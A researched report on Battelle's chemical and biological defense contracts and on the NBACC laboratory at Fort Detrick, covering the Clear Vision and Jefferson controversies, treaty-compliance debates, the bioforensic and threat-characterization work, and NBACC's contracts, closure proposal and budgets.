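# Battelle's biodefense work and the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center

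## What is Battelle, and what chemical and biological defense work does it do?

Battelle Memorial Institute is a non-profit research organization in Columbus, Ohio. It does contract research for governments and companies, and it manages national laboratories for the US government. Its founder, Gordon Battelle, studied metallurgy at Yale and thought science could help businesses solve their problems. He died in 1923 and left $1.5 million for an institute that would pursue education, discoveries and inventions. The institute opened in 1929, according to Tech Briefs' *Facility Focus* (2019). It started with metals research. In the 1940s its engineers helped turn an inventor's idea for dry copying into the first Xerox machines, and it later expanded into nuclear fuel, medicine, environmental cleanup and defense.

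Battelle is legally a charitable trust, organized as a non-profit corporation under Ohio law. The World Economic Forum's profile, *Battelle Memorial Institute*, attributes Battelle's tax exemption to its charitable, scientific and educational purposes. Battelle also bids for federal contracts and commercializes technology. This mix of charitable and commercial work led to a lawsuit over whether the institute was neglecting its philanthropic promises, which ran from 1969 to 1975 and ended in an $80 million settlement.

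Biodefense, the part of Battelle's business most relevant to this report, means measures to prevent, detect, withstand and investigate biological attacks. Many biodefense programs also cover natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, because hospitals need much the same tests and drugs whether or not the release was deliberate. Laboratories do this work at one of four biosafety levels, which rank how strictly they contain microbes. Level 1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. Level 3 is for pathogens that can cause serious or fatal disease when people inhale them. Anthrax bacteria are often handled at this level. Level 4 is for the most dangerous pathogens, such as Ebola virus, and staff wear air-supplied suits or work through sealed cabinets.

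### National laboratories and the rules for running them

Battelle's *National Laboratory Management and Operations* lists eight US laboratories under its management, seven for the Department of Energy and one for the Department of Homeland Security, plus a share in running Canada's nuclear laboratories. The government owns the US sites and a contractor operates them. Battelle usually operates its sites through a separate company, sometimes with partners. At Oak Ridge it partners with the University of Tennessee, and at Los Alamos with the University of California and the Texas A&M system. The Homeland Security laboratory is the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC) at Fort Detrick, Maryland, which analyzes evidence from suspected biological attacks and studies biological threats. It is run by Battelle National Biodefense Institute (BNBI), a company whose only member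 is Battelle.

NBACC is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). A contractor runs an FFRDC to meet a long-term government research need that the agency's own staff and ordinary contractors can't meet as well. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs federal purchasing, sets the rules in section 35.017, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. A center gets closer to the government than an ordinary contractor does. It can work with government employees, use government facilities, and see confidential information that belongs to agencies or to the companies that supply them. In return, it must operate in the public interest, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to the agency that sponsors it.

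A company that makes a biological detector may have to show its designs to a center that advises the government on detectors. That would be foolish if the center could then bid against the company. Under the regulation, a center therefore should not use its privileged information or facilities to compete with the private sector. A center may work for agencies other than its sponsor, but only when private firms do not offer the work.

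Section 35.017 allows a center to be a separate operating unit of a larger organization, and it places the duties on the center. It does not stop the parent from seeking other federal business. Battelle, as BNBI's parent, seeks a good deal of it, some from agencies with a direct interest in biological threats. Much therefore depends on whether, in practice, BNBI's staff keep what they learn at NBACC from the people who write Battelle's bids.

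### The defense contracts

That other business includes testing vaccines and drugs. Researchers cannot deliberately infect people with Ebola to test a treatment, so regulators may have to rely on animal studies, which need dependable ways to measure infection. In August 2026 the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the federal health agency that funds medical defenses against such threats, gave Battelle an order for laboratory tests that assess infection with filoviruses, the family that includes Ebola, in nonhuman primates. HigherGov (2026), a contract database, lists the order's value as up to $14.3 million over up to five years, of which BARDA had committed $6.8 million at the start.

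BARDA also pays Battelle for chemical work under a contract for its Nonclinical Chemical Network. "Nonclinical" research is done in laboratories and animals, without human patients. A notice of April 22, 2026, which appears in Govly's *Ceiling Increase for Nonclinical Chemical Network IDIQ Contract with Battelle Memorial Institute* (2026), raised the contract's ceiling from $45 million to $67.5 million. The ceiling is the most that BARDA may order, and actual spending can be well below it. BARDA needed the higher ceiling for changes to two existing orders and for one new order that it planned to give Battelle without competition.

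Battelle has a separate program for nerve agents, chemical weapons that disrupt the body's control of muscles and breathing. In September 2024, it announced that the Defense Department had chosen it and a subcontractor, CMC Pharmaceuticals, to develop an improved treatment for soldiers exposed to these agents (Battelle, 2024). The contract was worth over $53 million across six and a half years and was meant to fund the drug's development through approval by the Food and Drug Administration. On October 14, 2026, Battelle reported that the two were still advancing nerve agent countermeasures for the department, which now uses the name Department of War. This is presumably the same program, though Battelle gave no new value for it in the October summary.

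Battelle also supports test ranges, including Dugway Proving Ground, an 800,000-acre Army site in Utah where the military tests defenses against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In January, Battelle became a major subcontractor there to a smaller firm, SA-TECH, on a seven-year contract worth more than $100 million in total (Battelle, 2026). Battelle did not give the value of its own share. The work includes planning tests, calibrating instruments, staffing high-hazard laboratories and monitoring chemical agents. Battelle had worked at Dugway until 2004, and its managers described the award as a return.

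Battelle also works abroad. On February 25, Battelle (2026) announced that it was the sole winner of the Scientific and Technical Engagement Partnership 2.0 (STEP 2.0), an award from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that works against weapons of mass destruction. The award has a base value of $52.9 million and could reach $93.3 million. Under it, Battelle will help partner countries detect, characterize and report disease. The theory is that an outbreak caught early overseas is less of a danger to American troops and to the United States. This work overlaps with ordinary public health, because a laboratory that can identify a deliberate release can also identify a natural outbreak.

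Adding these sums would give a misleading total because one is a ceiling, another covers work that a different company leads, and the STEP 2.0 maximum depends on the agency extending the contract beyond its base period.

### Clear Vision and Jefferson

The projects that made Battelle's biological work controversial were secret until September 4, 2001, when *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) described them in The New York Times. The article identified three efforts, which were a replica of a Soviet germ bomb, a plan to create a modified anthrax strain, and a small mock germ factory in the Nevada desert. Battelle reportedly took part in the bomb and anthrax projects, while the factory belonged to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. At a Pentagon press conference that day, spokeswoman Victoria Clarke called the factory "the Battelle facility"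 and immediately corrected herself.

All three raised questions under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The treaty has been in force since March 1975, and the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs now counts 189 states as parties. The office's web page *Biological Weapons Convention* gives the wording of Article I.

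Article I deals with germs and weapons separately. It allows a state to develop or keep germs and toxins only in types and quantities that have a justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It sets no limit in grams and lists no forbidden organisms. A laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but it would breach the treaty by keeping a type or amount that no peaceful purpose explains. The ban on weapons, equipment and means of delivery covers anything designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". This ban does not mention protective purposes, and the dispute over the replica bomb was largely about what that omission means.

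The replica came from Clear Vision, a project that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began in 1997. According to Miller and colleagues, the agency had reports that at least one country was trying to buy Soviet-made bomblets, small bombs for releasing germs. The CIA tried to find or buy one, and when that failed, it turned to a model and ran two sets of tests at Battelle to learn how well the design would work. The tests used harmless substitutes for germs, and intelligence officials said the model lacked a fuse and other parts that a working bomb needs. The project ended in 2000.

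Who built the model is less certain. Miller and colleagues write that the CIA built it and that only the testing took place at Battelle. The arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker writes in his 2004 article *Biological Threat Assessment* that Battelle also reconstructed the bomblet, under a CIA contract. Tucker's cited source for the three projects is the Times report itself, so the narrower claim that Battelle hosted the tests deserves more trust, though Battelle may have done more.

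CIA lawyers approved Clear Vision because its intent was defensive. The White House learned of it only after it was under way, and some of President Clinton's aides doubted that the benefits justified the risks. A White House lawyer then led a review by several departments, which found no violation, and the tests went ahead. After the tests ended, the departments debated the question again and could not agree. A State Department official held that the treaty barred even a partial model of a germ bomb, whatever the reason for building it.

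Tucker gives a practical argument for that reading. Judging whether a stock of germs is peaceful already means judging intent. If a state could also build munitions and call them research, it could assemble every component of a weapon under cover of defense, and no outsider could show that it had broken the treaty. Critics therefore took the ban on weapons to be unconditional. Bush administration officials disagreed, and one told the Times that the treaty allows research on both microbes and munitions for "protective or defensive purposes". This is a generous paraphrase of Article I, because it extends the exception for germs to weapons. The better defense relies on the words "designed to use". A device with no fuse, built to measure a threat, is arguably not designed for hostile use, though the treaty's text does not settle the point.

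Jefferson was a Defense Intelligence Agency project. At the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001) on September 4, Clarke said it had run since 1997, aimed to prevent surprise in chemical and biological warfare, and included reviewing literature and consulting others. Writers often use the name for only the anthrax plan, which came later. In 1997 Russian scientists published an account of a modified anthrax strain that resisted Russia's vaccine, at least in hamsters. The Pentagon was then deciding to vaccinate American troops with a different vaccine. American officials asked for a sample of the strain and did not get it. The CIA drew up plans to reproduce it, then hesitated because it had no specific report that an adversary was turning the strain into a weapon. In 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency took over the plan.

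The stated purpose was to find out whether the American vaccine would still protect soldiers. Once the story was out, the Pentagon was open about its plans. *DIA Hopes to Grow Anthrax Variant to Test Vaccine* (Rhem, 2001), an article from the military's own press service, reported that the DIA meant to develop the strain as soon as the legal work was done. Clarke told reporters that nobody in the US government had yet made the strain.

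Battelle was to make the anthrax strain. The Times reported that officials had already selected Battelle and that the work would involve its laboratory at West Jefferson, Ohio. Two months later, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Approves Development of Enhanced Anthrax* (2001), a Defense Intelligence Agency official said only that Battelle would "most likely" be the contractor. By then Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had approved the project, in mid-October, after a review found "no legal roadblocks". But his approval does not show that anyone made the strain. The United States was still waiting for Russia to export a sample, and a US official told the Arms Control Association that the sample's arrival could make the project moot.

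Clarke's legal defense was that the treaty lets a state hold "small quantities of a known agent" for protective study. The treaty doesn't use those words, and it requires a state to justify the type of agent as well as the quantity. Jefferson had a fairly strong justification, since testing a vaccine that soldiers were already receiving is a protective purpose on any reading of the treaty. It was still debatable whether a result in hamsters, with no sign of a related weapon, was reason enough to create a more dangerous germ.

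Lawyers and diplomats outside the government disagreed about how serious this was. In *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, Brugger reported that autumn that Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called the administration's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation". James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, thought the research as reporters described it to him was "foolish, but not illegal". He said such experiments could be justified, but he objected to the secrecy and thought scientists and the public should be able to examine them.

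Weeks before the disclosures, the Bush administration had rejected a draft agreement that would have let inspectors into defensive laboratories. Miller and colleagues named West Jefferson as a likely site for inspection, and administration officials told them that keeping such projects secret was a significant reason for the rejection. Asked whether the two were connected, Clarke answered "Absolutely not", but she went on to list the exposure of American biodefense capabilities among the draft's faults. The United States had also left the projects out of the yearly declarations that parties to the treaty make to reassure one another about their biodefense work. Tucker wrote that the omission damaged Washington's credibility when it described its biodefense program as benign, because it had long held up its own declarations as the standard for others. A European official told Brugger that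 other governments would now find it easier to describe questionable work of their own as biodefense.

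## What does NBACC do, and is it compatible with the ban on biological weapons?

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores reached members of Congress and news organizations, and five Americans died. Investigators could identify the bacteria, but no national laboratory had the job of tracing them. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) the following year, and the department planned NBACC to do that work and to study which biological attacks the country should prepare for. DHS's 2020 web page *National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* calls it the first national laboratory the department created.

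Officials told Congress in 2003 that NBACC would have four centers, in 2004 that it would have three, and in 2005 that it would have two, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (2007). The two that remained are the Biological Threat Characterization Center, which experiments on dangerous microbes, and the National Bioforensic Analysis Center, which examines evidence. An April 2004 presidential directive made the forensic center the lead federal laboratory for analyzing material from biological crimes and attacks.

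Construction at Fort Detrick began in June 2006. The Federation of American Scientists gives the building's size as 160,000 gross square feet, with laboratories at biosafety levels 2, 3 and 4. The builders designed it so that the government could certify the whole building for the most restricted intelligence material. According to the documents for the first operating contract, the center would have about 120 staff, and more than 95 percent of them would eventually need a top-secret clearance.

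Despite those clearances, most projects were unclassified, according to Okutani's (2007) *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC*, which drew on interviews with officials. Some projects were secret from the start because they used intelligence, and others became secret when their results exposed a weakness in the country's defenses.

### Measuring a threat

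Threat characterization means measuring how dangerous an agent would be if someone used it in an attack. A planner estimating how many hospital beds a city would need has to know how long the agent survives outside the body, how much of it makes a person ill, and how severe the illness is. An error in any of these figures leads to an error in the casualty estimate.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in October 2017 that NBACC takes its research questions mainly from gaps in the department's bioterrorism risk assessment (GAO). In 2007 the center ran 35 to 50 projects and spent most of the money on well-known agents. The answers also go to other departments. Before the government can buy a drug or vaccine through Project BioShield, its fund for medical defenses, the Secretary of Homeland Security must find that the agent is a "material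 threat", and the threat center helps make that assessment.

An NBACC official told Okutani that changing certain standards, such as temperature settings, could remove a threat to the water supply. The department passed the finding to the Department of Agriculture, which could revise the standards without publicizing the reason. If the account is right, this was cheap and effective protection, but nobody outside the government can check it.

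The center's work on COVID-19 is much easier to examine. In *Airborne SARS-CoV-2 Is Rapidly Inactivated by Simulated Sunlight* (2020), NBACC scientists measured how quickly the virus stops being infectious in the air. They suspended it in fine particles of simulated saliva and exposed the particles to artificial sunlight. According to the review *On-site airborne pathogen detection for infection risk mitigation*, the chamber was a rotating drum and the lamp reproduced the ultraviolet part of sunlight. The scientists compared darkness with two strengths of light, one typical of late winter or early fall and the other of summer. They also tested humidity levels of 20, 37, 53 and 70 percent, according to another review, *Environmental factors involved in SARS-CoV-2 transmission*.

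The results are decay rates. If the virus loses the same fraction of its infectivity every minute, the share left after t minutes is e^(−kt), where k is the decay rate. A 90 percent loss leaves one tenth, so k is ln 10 (about 2.303) divided by the time that loss takes in minutes. The half-life, the time it takes to lose half the infectivity, is ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by k. In the weaker sunlight, the virus lost 90 percent of its infectivity in 19 minutes, so k was 0.121 per minute and the half-life was 5.7 minutes.

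| Light | Time to 90% loss | Mean decay rate per minute (± standard deviation) | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 286 minutes | 0.008 ± 0.011 | about 86 minutes |
| Late winter or early fall | 19 minutes | 0.121 ± 0.017 | 5.7 minutes |
| Summer | 8 minutes | 0.306 ± 0.097 | 2.3 minutes |

The summer row looks slightly inconsistent because of rounding. Exactly 8 minutes would give a rate of 0.288, while the measured mean of 0.306 corresponds to about 7.5 minutes. The figure for darkness is much less certain because its standard deviation is larger than the rate. It is safer to conclude that the virus decayed very slowly without light than to treat the 286 minutes as precise. Humidity alone made no significant difference.

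The fluid around the virus did matter, which limits how widely NBACC's results apply. In *Simulated sunlight decreases the viability of SARS-CoV-2 in mucus* (Sloan, Cutts and colleagues, 2021), inactivating the virus took 37 minutes of artificial sunlight in a laboratory medium and 107 minutes in mucus. That study concerned contaminated surfaces and measured a different endpoint, so its times do not contradict NBACC's, but real mucus may protect the virus better than simulated saliva does. How sunlight inactivates the virus is also unsettled. UC Santa Barbara's *UVB Radiation Alone May Not Explain Sunlight Inactivation of SARS-CoV-2* (2021) describes research in which sunlight worked about ten times faster than established theory predicts. NBACC's experiment supports the general advice that the virus survives longer in the air indoors than in sunshine. It cannot give a safe time or distance,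 because that also depends on how much virus one person breathes out and how much another must breathe in to become infected.

### From an FBI sample to a finding

The forensic center works mostly for the FBI, which investigates biological crimes. One of its cases involved ricin, a poison from castor beans, that someone sent to the president in 2013. According to GAO's *Bioforensics* (2017), the FBI brings a sample to Fort Detrick, where staff record who has handled it and plan the analysis.

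Some tests look for a particular agent, so staff need a good guess about what is in the sample. They may try to grow a microbe, search for a known stretch of its DNA or use antibodies that bind to a known toxin. Since 2010 DHS has put more effort into methods that don't require such a guess. Sequencing can read the DNA of whatever organisms are present, mass spectrometry can identify proteins and other chemicals, and electron microscopes can show the size, shape and composition of particles. Scientists then compare the results with reference samples of known origin. The findings become leads for the FBI or, if a judge accepts the methods as reliable, evidence in court.

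Bioforensic analysis is now much faster than it was in 2001. Daniel Gerstein, a former head of the department's science directorate, said in 2017 that analyses that had taken months and 12 facilities now took NBACC a couple of days. That year, former senator Joseph Lieberman of the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense called NBACC the only US facility with the bioforensic capability the FBI needed.

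Identifying the agent is only the first step in attribution, which means establishing where the agent came from and who used it. Suppose the DNA of an agent found in a letter matches DNA from a laboratory flask. The match is strong evidence about the source only if scientists know how rare that DNA is in other laboratories. Even a perfect match identifies only the flask, and several people may have had access to it. To identify the person who used the agent, investigators also need ordinary evidence such as fingerprints, documents and witnesses.

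The anthrax case shows how large that gap can be. The FBI closed the case in 2010 after concluding that a scientist at the Army's infectious disease institute had acted alone. In 2011, a National Research Council committee reported that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. This does not clear the scientist, because the FBI also had other evidence, but the case never went to trial.

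GAO found in 2017 that important weaknesses remained. DHS and the FBI said they could not adequately characterize novel or engineered organisms, or express how uncertain they were about complex samples. They also lacked some of the reference samples and statistical methods needed to judge how strong the evidence from a match is. DHS had never formally listed these gaps, and it accepted GAO's recommendation to do so. It expected to finish some of the improvements around 2025.

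### The treaty objection

Forensic work has drawn little criticism under the Biological Weapons Convention, since it begins after somebody else has committed a crime. The threat center is more controversial. In February 2004 Lieutenant Colonel George Korch, then NBACC's deputy director, gave a talk at a military pest-control workshop in Florida. On one slide he summarized the planned work as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". Enemark pointed out in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* that the same words would describe an offensive weapons program.

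*Biodefense crossing the line*, a commentary written in 2004 by Milton Leitenberg, James Leonard and Richard Spertzel, protested the slides and noted that the official link to the talk had stopped working. Leitenberg was an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, Leonard was the former treaty negotiator, and Spertzel had worked in Army biodefense and as a United Nations weapons inspector. The Federation of American Scientists quotes Leitenberg as saying elsewhere that detailed modeling of how an attacker might produce an agent meant "you've crossed the line".

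As a legal claim, this goes too far. Article I does not mention research, and a computer model is not an agent or a weapon. Enemark, who was also critical of NBACC, accepted that modeling a smallpox attack is lawful. He was more worried about engineering new pathogens and testing whether they would work as weapons, both of which he thought arguably breach the treaty. David Huxsoll, then commander of the Army's infectious disease institute, had taken a similar view in 1989, when he told a Senate committee that the treaty prohibited research to make microbes more virulent, more stable or easier to spread. Huxsoll's limit is stricter than the treaty's wording, under which the test is whether the work has a peaceful justification. Still, it's awkward for the government that one of its own senior biodefense officials had drawn the same line as its later critics.

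Even lawful work can look like preparation for an attack. Tucker calls this a security dilemma because other governments cannot see American intentions and so respond to American capabilities, perhaps by starting similar programs. The United States judges its rivals the same way. Enemark cites a 2005 State Department report that accused China of keeping parts of an offensive program and pointed to published Chinese studies of how stable bacteria are in the air. NBACC's sunlight experiment also measured airborne stability. Its public health purpose was obvious and it appeared in a journal, but if similar work were classified, a rival government would see neither a publication nor a clear public health purpose.

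Tucker also feared that dangerous organisms or knowledge would leak, and he thought a trusted insider was more likely to be responsible than a burglar. He wrote this in 2004, when the anthrax case was unsolved. If the FBI's later conclusion is correct, an insider at Fort Detrick, where NBACC now stands, carried out the worst biological attack in recent American history.

He also doubted whether guessing at future weapons helps at all, since analysts tend to assume that an enemy would solve a problem as they would. American and British planners made this mistake during the Second World War, when they supposed that Germany had moved ahead of them on anthrax bombs. Okutani writes that Germany had no such program and that Japan had worked along different lines.

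Petro and Carus (2005) argued for the center in *Biological threat characterization research*. They wrote that intelligence about biological weapons is often vague or late, that advances in biology keep adding to the list of possible threats, and that without measurements the government would have to divide its biodefense money by guesswork. This argument is convincing for agents that already exist, because an experiment may show that a feared agent dies quickly in the air, and the government can then spend less on it. It is much less convincing for imagined organisms, which somebody has to make before anyone can measure them.

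In May 2008 NBACC's director, Patrick Fitch, said that the laboratory did not create threats in order to study them. Colonel Gerald Parker, who ran the department's threat analysis program, had been more precise in 2004. He said the department would not make organisms more harmful for "what-if" studies, but if validated information suggested that somebody else had done so, it might have to test whether this was feasible and whether American defenses would still work. This was also the reasoning behind Jefferson, the Pentagon's plan to reproduce Russia's modified anthrax. Tucker would have allowed such tests on rare occasions if the president authorized them and several agencies reviewed them, so the two sides disagreed less about the experiments than about who should approve them.

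### What internal review can prove

DHS's own officials judge whether its research complies with arms control agreements. An August 2005 directive requires the department to check projects before funding them, and again if they change significantly. The Compliance Review Group makes the decisions. When Okutani described the group in 2007, the deputy secretary chaired it, and its members included the department's general counsel and its head of policy. If they could not agree, the secretary decided.

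The project's leader first writes a summary and answers 22 questions. Seven are about experiments that worry biosecurity experts, such as making an agent more harmful or resistant to treatment. The rest cover the project's organisms, equipment, purpose and intent. A separate compliance office then sorts the projects. Those that raise no concern are described to the group in a few paragraphs of a briefing book. Those that might look suspicious, including studies of how an agent could be produced or spread, also get a spoken briefing. Projects that involve one of the seven types of experiment, or that raise questions about intent, need the members' signatures.

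This is a serious procedure, and it makes senior officials answerable for the riskiest work. It also depends heavily on the staff who sort the projects. By July 2007 the group had met four times and reviewed hundreds of projects, so its members can't have looked closely at most of them. The group also wasn't fully separate from the research. Its executive secretary, John Vitko, was responsible for bringing doubtful projects to it. He had testified to Congress in 2005 as director of the department's biological countermeasures portfolio, which included NBACC.

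The checklist also has a legal weakness. One question is whether a project involves an agent or delivery system "for use as a weapon". The American criminal law on biological weapons uses the same phrase, and Enemark notes that this law exempts delivery systems with a peaceful purpose. The treaty contains no such exemption. Someone building a device for defensive tests could therefore truthfully answer no. Another question covers spraying devices and similar equipment, so the reviewers would still learn of the device, but they would have to decide which reading of the treaty to apply. Officials had failed to agree on how to read the treaty in the case of Clear Vision, the CIA's replica of a Soviet germ bomb.

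Outside checks were limited. Battelle set up a scientific council in 2007 to review NBACC's work, but its members' names were not public, and it could raise concerns but not recommend changes. The National Academy of Sciences examined the risk assessment's method but not its findings. A presidential directive in mid-2007 created an interagency review group, roughly what Tucker had asked for. The government did not publish the directive, so outsiders knew little about who sat on the group or how it worked.

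NBACC's stated mission is compatible with the treaty. Measuring existing pathogens in small quantities to guide vaccines and emergency plans is clearly protective, and the critics were objecting to plans in a slide show, not to a known experiment. But the treaty applies to each project, and when a project is classified, outsiders can learn from internal review only that a procedure exists. They cannot tell whether the summaries were complete, how the lawyers interpreted the treaty, or what the lawyers approved.

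More openness would help, but an attacker would learn from some results where the country is weak. Tucker proposed that the United States list every biodefense project, including classified ones, in its yearly treaty declarations and leave out sensitive technical details. The Army's program of the 1980s went further, keeping its work unclassified even after a suspicious anthrax outbreak in the Soviet Union. Foreign scientists worked in its laboratories, and American and Argentine researchers together developed a vaccine against Argentine hemorrhagic fever. Okutani doubts that a foreign government would let Americans test a drug on its citizens if the drug came from a secret program.

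## Who pays for NBACC, who runs it, and why has its future been in doubt?

The Science and Technology Directorate (S&T), the research arm of the Department of Homeland Security, sponsors NBACC and pays BNBI to run it. The FBI helps pay for the forensic work. BNBI has run the center from the start, under contracts DHS awarded in 2006 and 2015. In 2017 the White House proposed closing NBACC. The center stayed open, but DHS could place new orders under the 2015 contract only until July 21, 2026.

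### The 2006 and 2015 contracts

DHS chose BNBI to run NBACC in December 2006, while the laboratory was still under construction. The Department of Homeland Security (2006) valued the first contract at $250 million over five years. Five possible one-year extensions would bring the projected cost to $500 million.

BNBI won the second contract in September 2015, against one other bidder. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) award notice, *NBACC FFRDC* (2015), gives an estimated cost of $480.6 million for ten years of work, including every option and extension. DHS committed only $4 million at the start and planned to add the rest in stages.

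BNBI's contract with DHS could last up to ten years, but the full term was not guaranteed. According to the trade newspaper Defense Daily, it had a one-year base period and four one-year options, and BNBI could earn up to five more years through exemplary performance.

Under the contract, DHS reimburses BNBI's costs and pays it a fee. The fee is fixed for some of the work, so BNBI earns no extra profit by spending more but has little financial reason to spend less. For the rest, the fee depends partly on how well DHS thinks BNBI has performed. Congress bars DHS from paying such award fees for unsatisfactory work, a rule listed among the continued provisions in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*.

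By June 30, 2026, DHS had raised the ceiling of the 2015 contract to $533.1 million and had obligated, or legally committed, $469.0 million, according to HigherGov's database entry for the contract, *HSHQDC15C00064*. The obligations average about $43.5 million a year, a little less than the $48 million a year DHS projected in 2015.

DHS put about $358.4 million of the money directly into the contract. The other $110.7 million went through separate orders, which the contract allows for analytic tasks and for work that other agencies request. DHS places some of these orders for its own purposes, including building repairs, so the $110.7 million does not measure outside demand.

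### Lovelace's protest

In 2015, Lovelace Scientific and Technical Services, evidently the other bidder, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to review the contract award. It argued that DHS had evaluated its proposal unreasonably and failed to address an apparent organizational conflict of interest. GAO rejected the protest, Defense Daily reported in February 2016.

An organizational conflict of interest arises when a contractor's other business could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage over competitors. Defense Daily did not describe the conflict Lovelace had in mind, but one possibility involves Battelle's testing business. NBACC's findings influence which drugs and vaccines the government buys, and Battelle sells the laboratory tests those products need. A finding that makes an agent look more dangerous could bring Battelle more work, even if nobody at NBACC intends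 that. Agencies usually try to manage such a conflict by separating the staff and information of the two businesses, without excluding the bidder.

In a protest, GAO asks whether the agency's judgment was reasonable and whether the agency followed the law and the terms of the competition. It does not rescore the proposals. It expects a protester alleging a conflict of interest to produce hard facts, not just suspicion, so Lovelace had a difficult case to make. GAO let the award stand, but it did not endorse BNBI as the better choice or settle whether Battelle's other business might conflict with NBACC's work in later years.

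The protest also delayed BNBI's work under the new contract until February 8, 2016, when DHS lifted a stop-work order 20 weeks after the award. The center didn't have to close in the meantime because DHS could extend the 2006 contract until late 2016.

### The plan to close the center

In May 2017, the Trump administration proposed closing NBACC in its budget for fiscal 2018, which began on October 1, 2017. Scientific work would stop by March 2018, and the building would close by September.

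The aim was to save money, and there is a reasonable case for it. Biological attacks are rare, but a high-containment laboratory must pay for air handling, security and trained staff even when it receives no samples. At the rate DHS had projected in 2015, running NBACC would cost about $48 million a year, which the department could have spent on threats it faces every day.

Much of the benefit also went to the FBI and to the health agencies that bought medical defenses. If those agencies valued the work, DHS could fairly ask them to pay for it or do it themselves. They had other places to do it, since NBACC was one of about seven US sites with biosafety level 4 laboratories. The Army and the National Institutes of Health both had laboratories on the same Fort Detrick campus.

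Representative John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, called the plan "deeply misguided" and promised to fight it. He described NBACC as a unique facility that protected the country against anthrax and ricin attacks. The center was in his district, so he also had local jobs to protect.

Daniel Gerstein, the former S&T head, was by then at the RAND Corporation, a research organization. He called the closure a "potentially devastating public health concern", because hundreds of new diseases had appeared in recent decades and the world had not shown that it could handle a major health crisis. NBACC had helped with one such crisis, the Ebola outbreak of 2014, when its scientists tested how long the virus stayed active on surfaces and how best to clean them.

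Tara Kirk Sell, Crystal Watson and Matthew Watson, researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argued in The Hill that losing NBACC would delay the answers officials would want in the first hours after an attack: what the pathogen was, whether it spread from person to person, and which drugs and vaccines would work. They wrote that many people would die as a result. Their argument is most convincing for an unfamiliar or altered agent. Public health laboratories can already test for many of the better-known agents, so losing NBACC would matter less to the treatment of patients with an ordinary strain of anthrax.

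Opponents also argued that replacing the center's services would cost more than keeping it open. Whether that was true depended on which services the government would replace. The building had cost $128 million, less than three years of operating costs at the projected rate, so the money spent on it was not a strong reason to keep it. The staff and procedures would have been harder to replace than the building, especially for the FBI, which needed evidence that would stand up in court. The case for saving money was therefore stronger for the threat experiments, some of which other laboratories could have taken on, than for the forensic work.

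Congress kept paying for the center, and it stayed open past both closing dates. If NBACC had closed as planned, it could not have run its COVID-19 experiments in 2020. This lends some support to Gerstein's argument, which he made more than two years before the pandemic.

### The FBI's share

By 2023, DHS and the FBI had agreed to share the cost of the forensic center. Making a laboratory's main users pay for it is one alternative to closing it. The Consortium of Forensic Science Organizations' *August 2023 Newsletter* (2023) reproduced an appropriations committee's statement that the center was operating under "a cost-sharing memorandum with the DHS". The committee provided $21.84 million for the FBI's role there. It did not say when the two agencies had signed the memorandum or whether the closure plan had prompted it.

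If the FBI paid nothing for the forensic work, it would have little reason to limit its requests. DHS has little reason to protect a service that benefits another department. Sharing the cost addresses both problems and gives the forensic center a second agency to argue for it when budgets are tight.

The sum was the same in fiscal 2026. The final agreement provided "up to $21,840,000 for the FBI's role", according to the Consortium of Forensic Science Organizations' *Budget Brief* (2026). This sets a maximum but no minimum, so the FBI may spend less. Because prices have risen since 2023, the same sum now buys less.

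Adding the FBI's $21.84 million to BNBI's average of $43.5 million a year would not give a reliable figure for NBACC's budget. Some of the FBI's money may reach BNBI through the contract, in which case the total would count it twice, and some may pay for the bureau's own staff and equipment.

The FBI's money also comes from a different spending law than DHS's, which helped in 2026. President Trump signed the law that funds the Justice Department, including the FBI, on January 23, according to *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, by the budget tracker fedbudgetguy. DHS did not get its own law until April 30, seven months into the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). The forensic work therefore had one source of full-year money three months before DHS had its own, while the threat experiments appear to depend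 much more on DHS.

### NBACC in the 2026 and 2027 budgets

The agreement on DHS spending for fiscal 2026 has no separate line for NBACC. HigherGov's partial breakdown of spending under the 2015 contract helps explain why the center is hard to find in the budget.

| S&T account | What the money paid for | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations and Support | Advisory and assistance services | $24.0 million | 30% |
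| Operations and Support | Operating and maintaining facilities | $15.7 million | 20% |
| Research and Development | Research contracts | $14.4 million | 18% |
| Procurement, Construction, and Improvements | Operating and maintaining facilities | $11.1 million | 14% |
| Operations and Support | Equipment | $8.1 million | 10% |

The shares imply a total of about $80 million, roughly a sixth of what DHS had obligated, so the proportions may not hold for the whole contract. But the money comes from at least three accounts, each of which also pays for things unrelated to NBACC.

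The "Laboratory Facilities" line, which readers are most likely to mistake for NBACC's budget, covers S&T's laboratories together. It was $128.4 million in fiscal 2025 and $127.9 million in the 2026 agreement, and the administration requested $136.8 million for 2027. The requested increase is a reason to doubt that the administration was planning to close laboratories again, but it does not guarantee NBACC any particular share.

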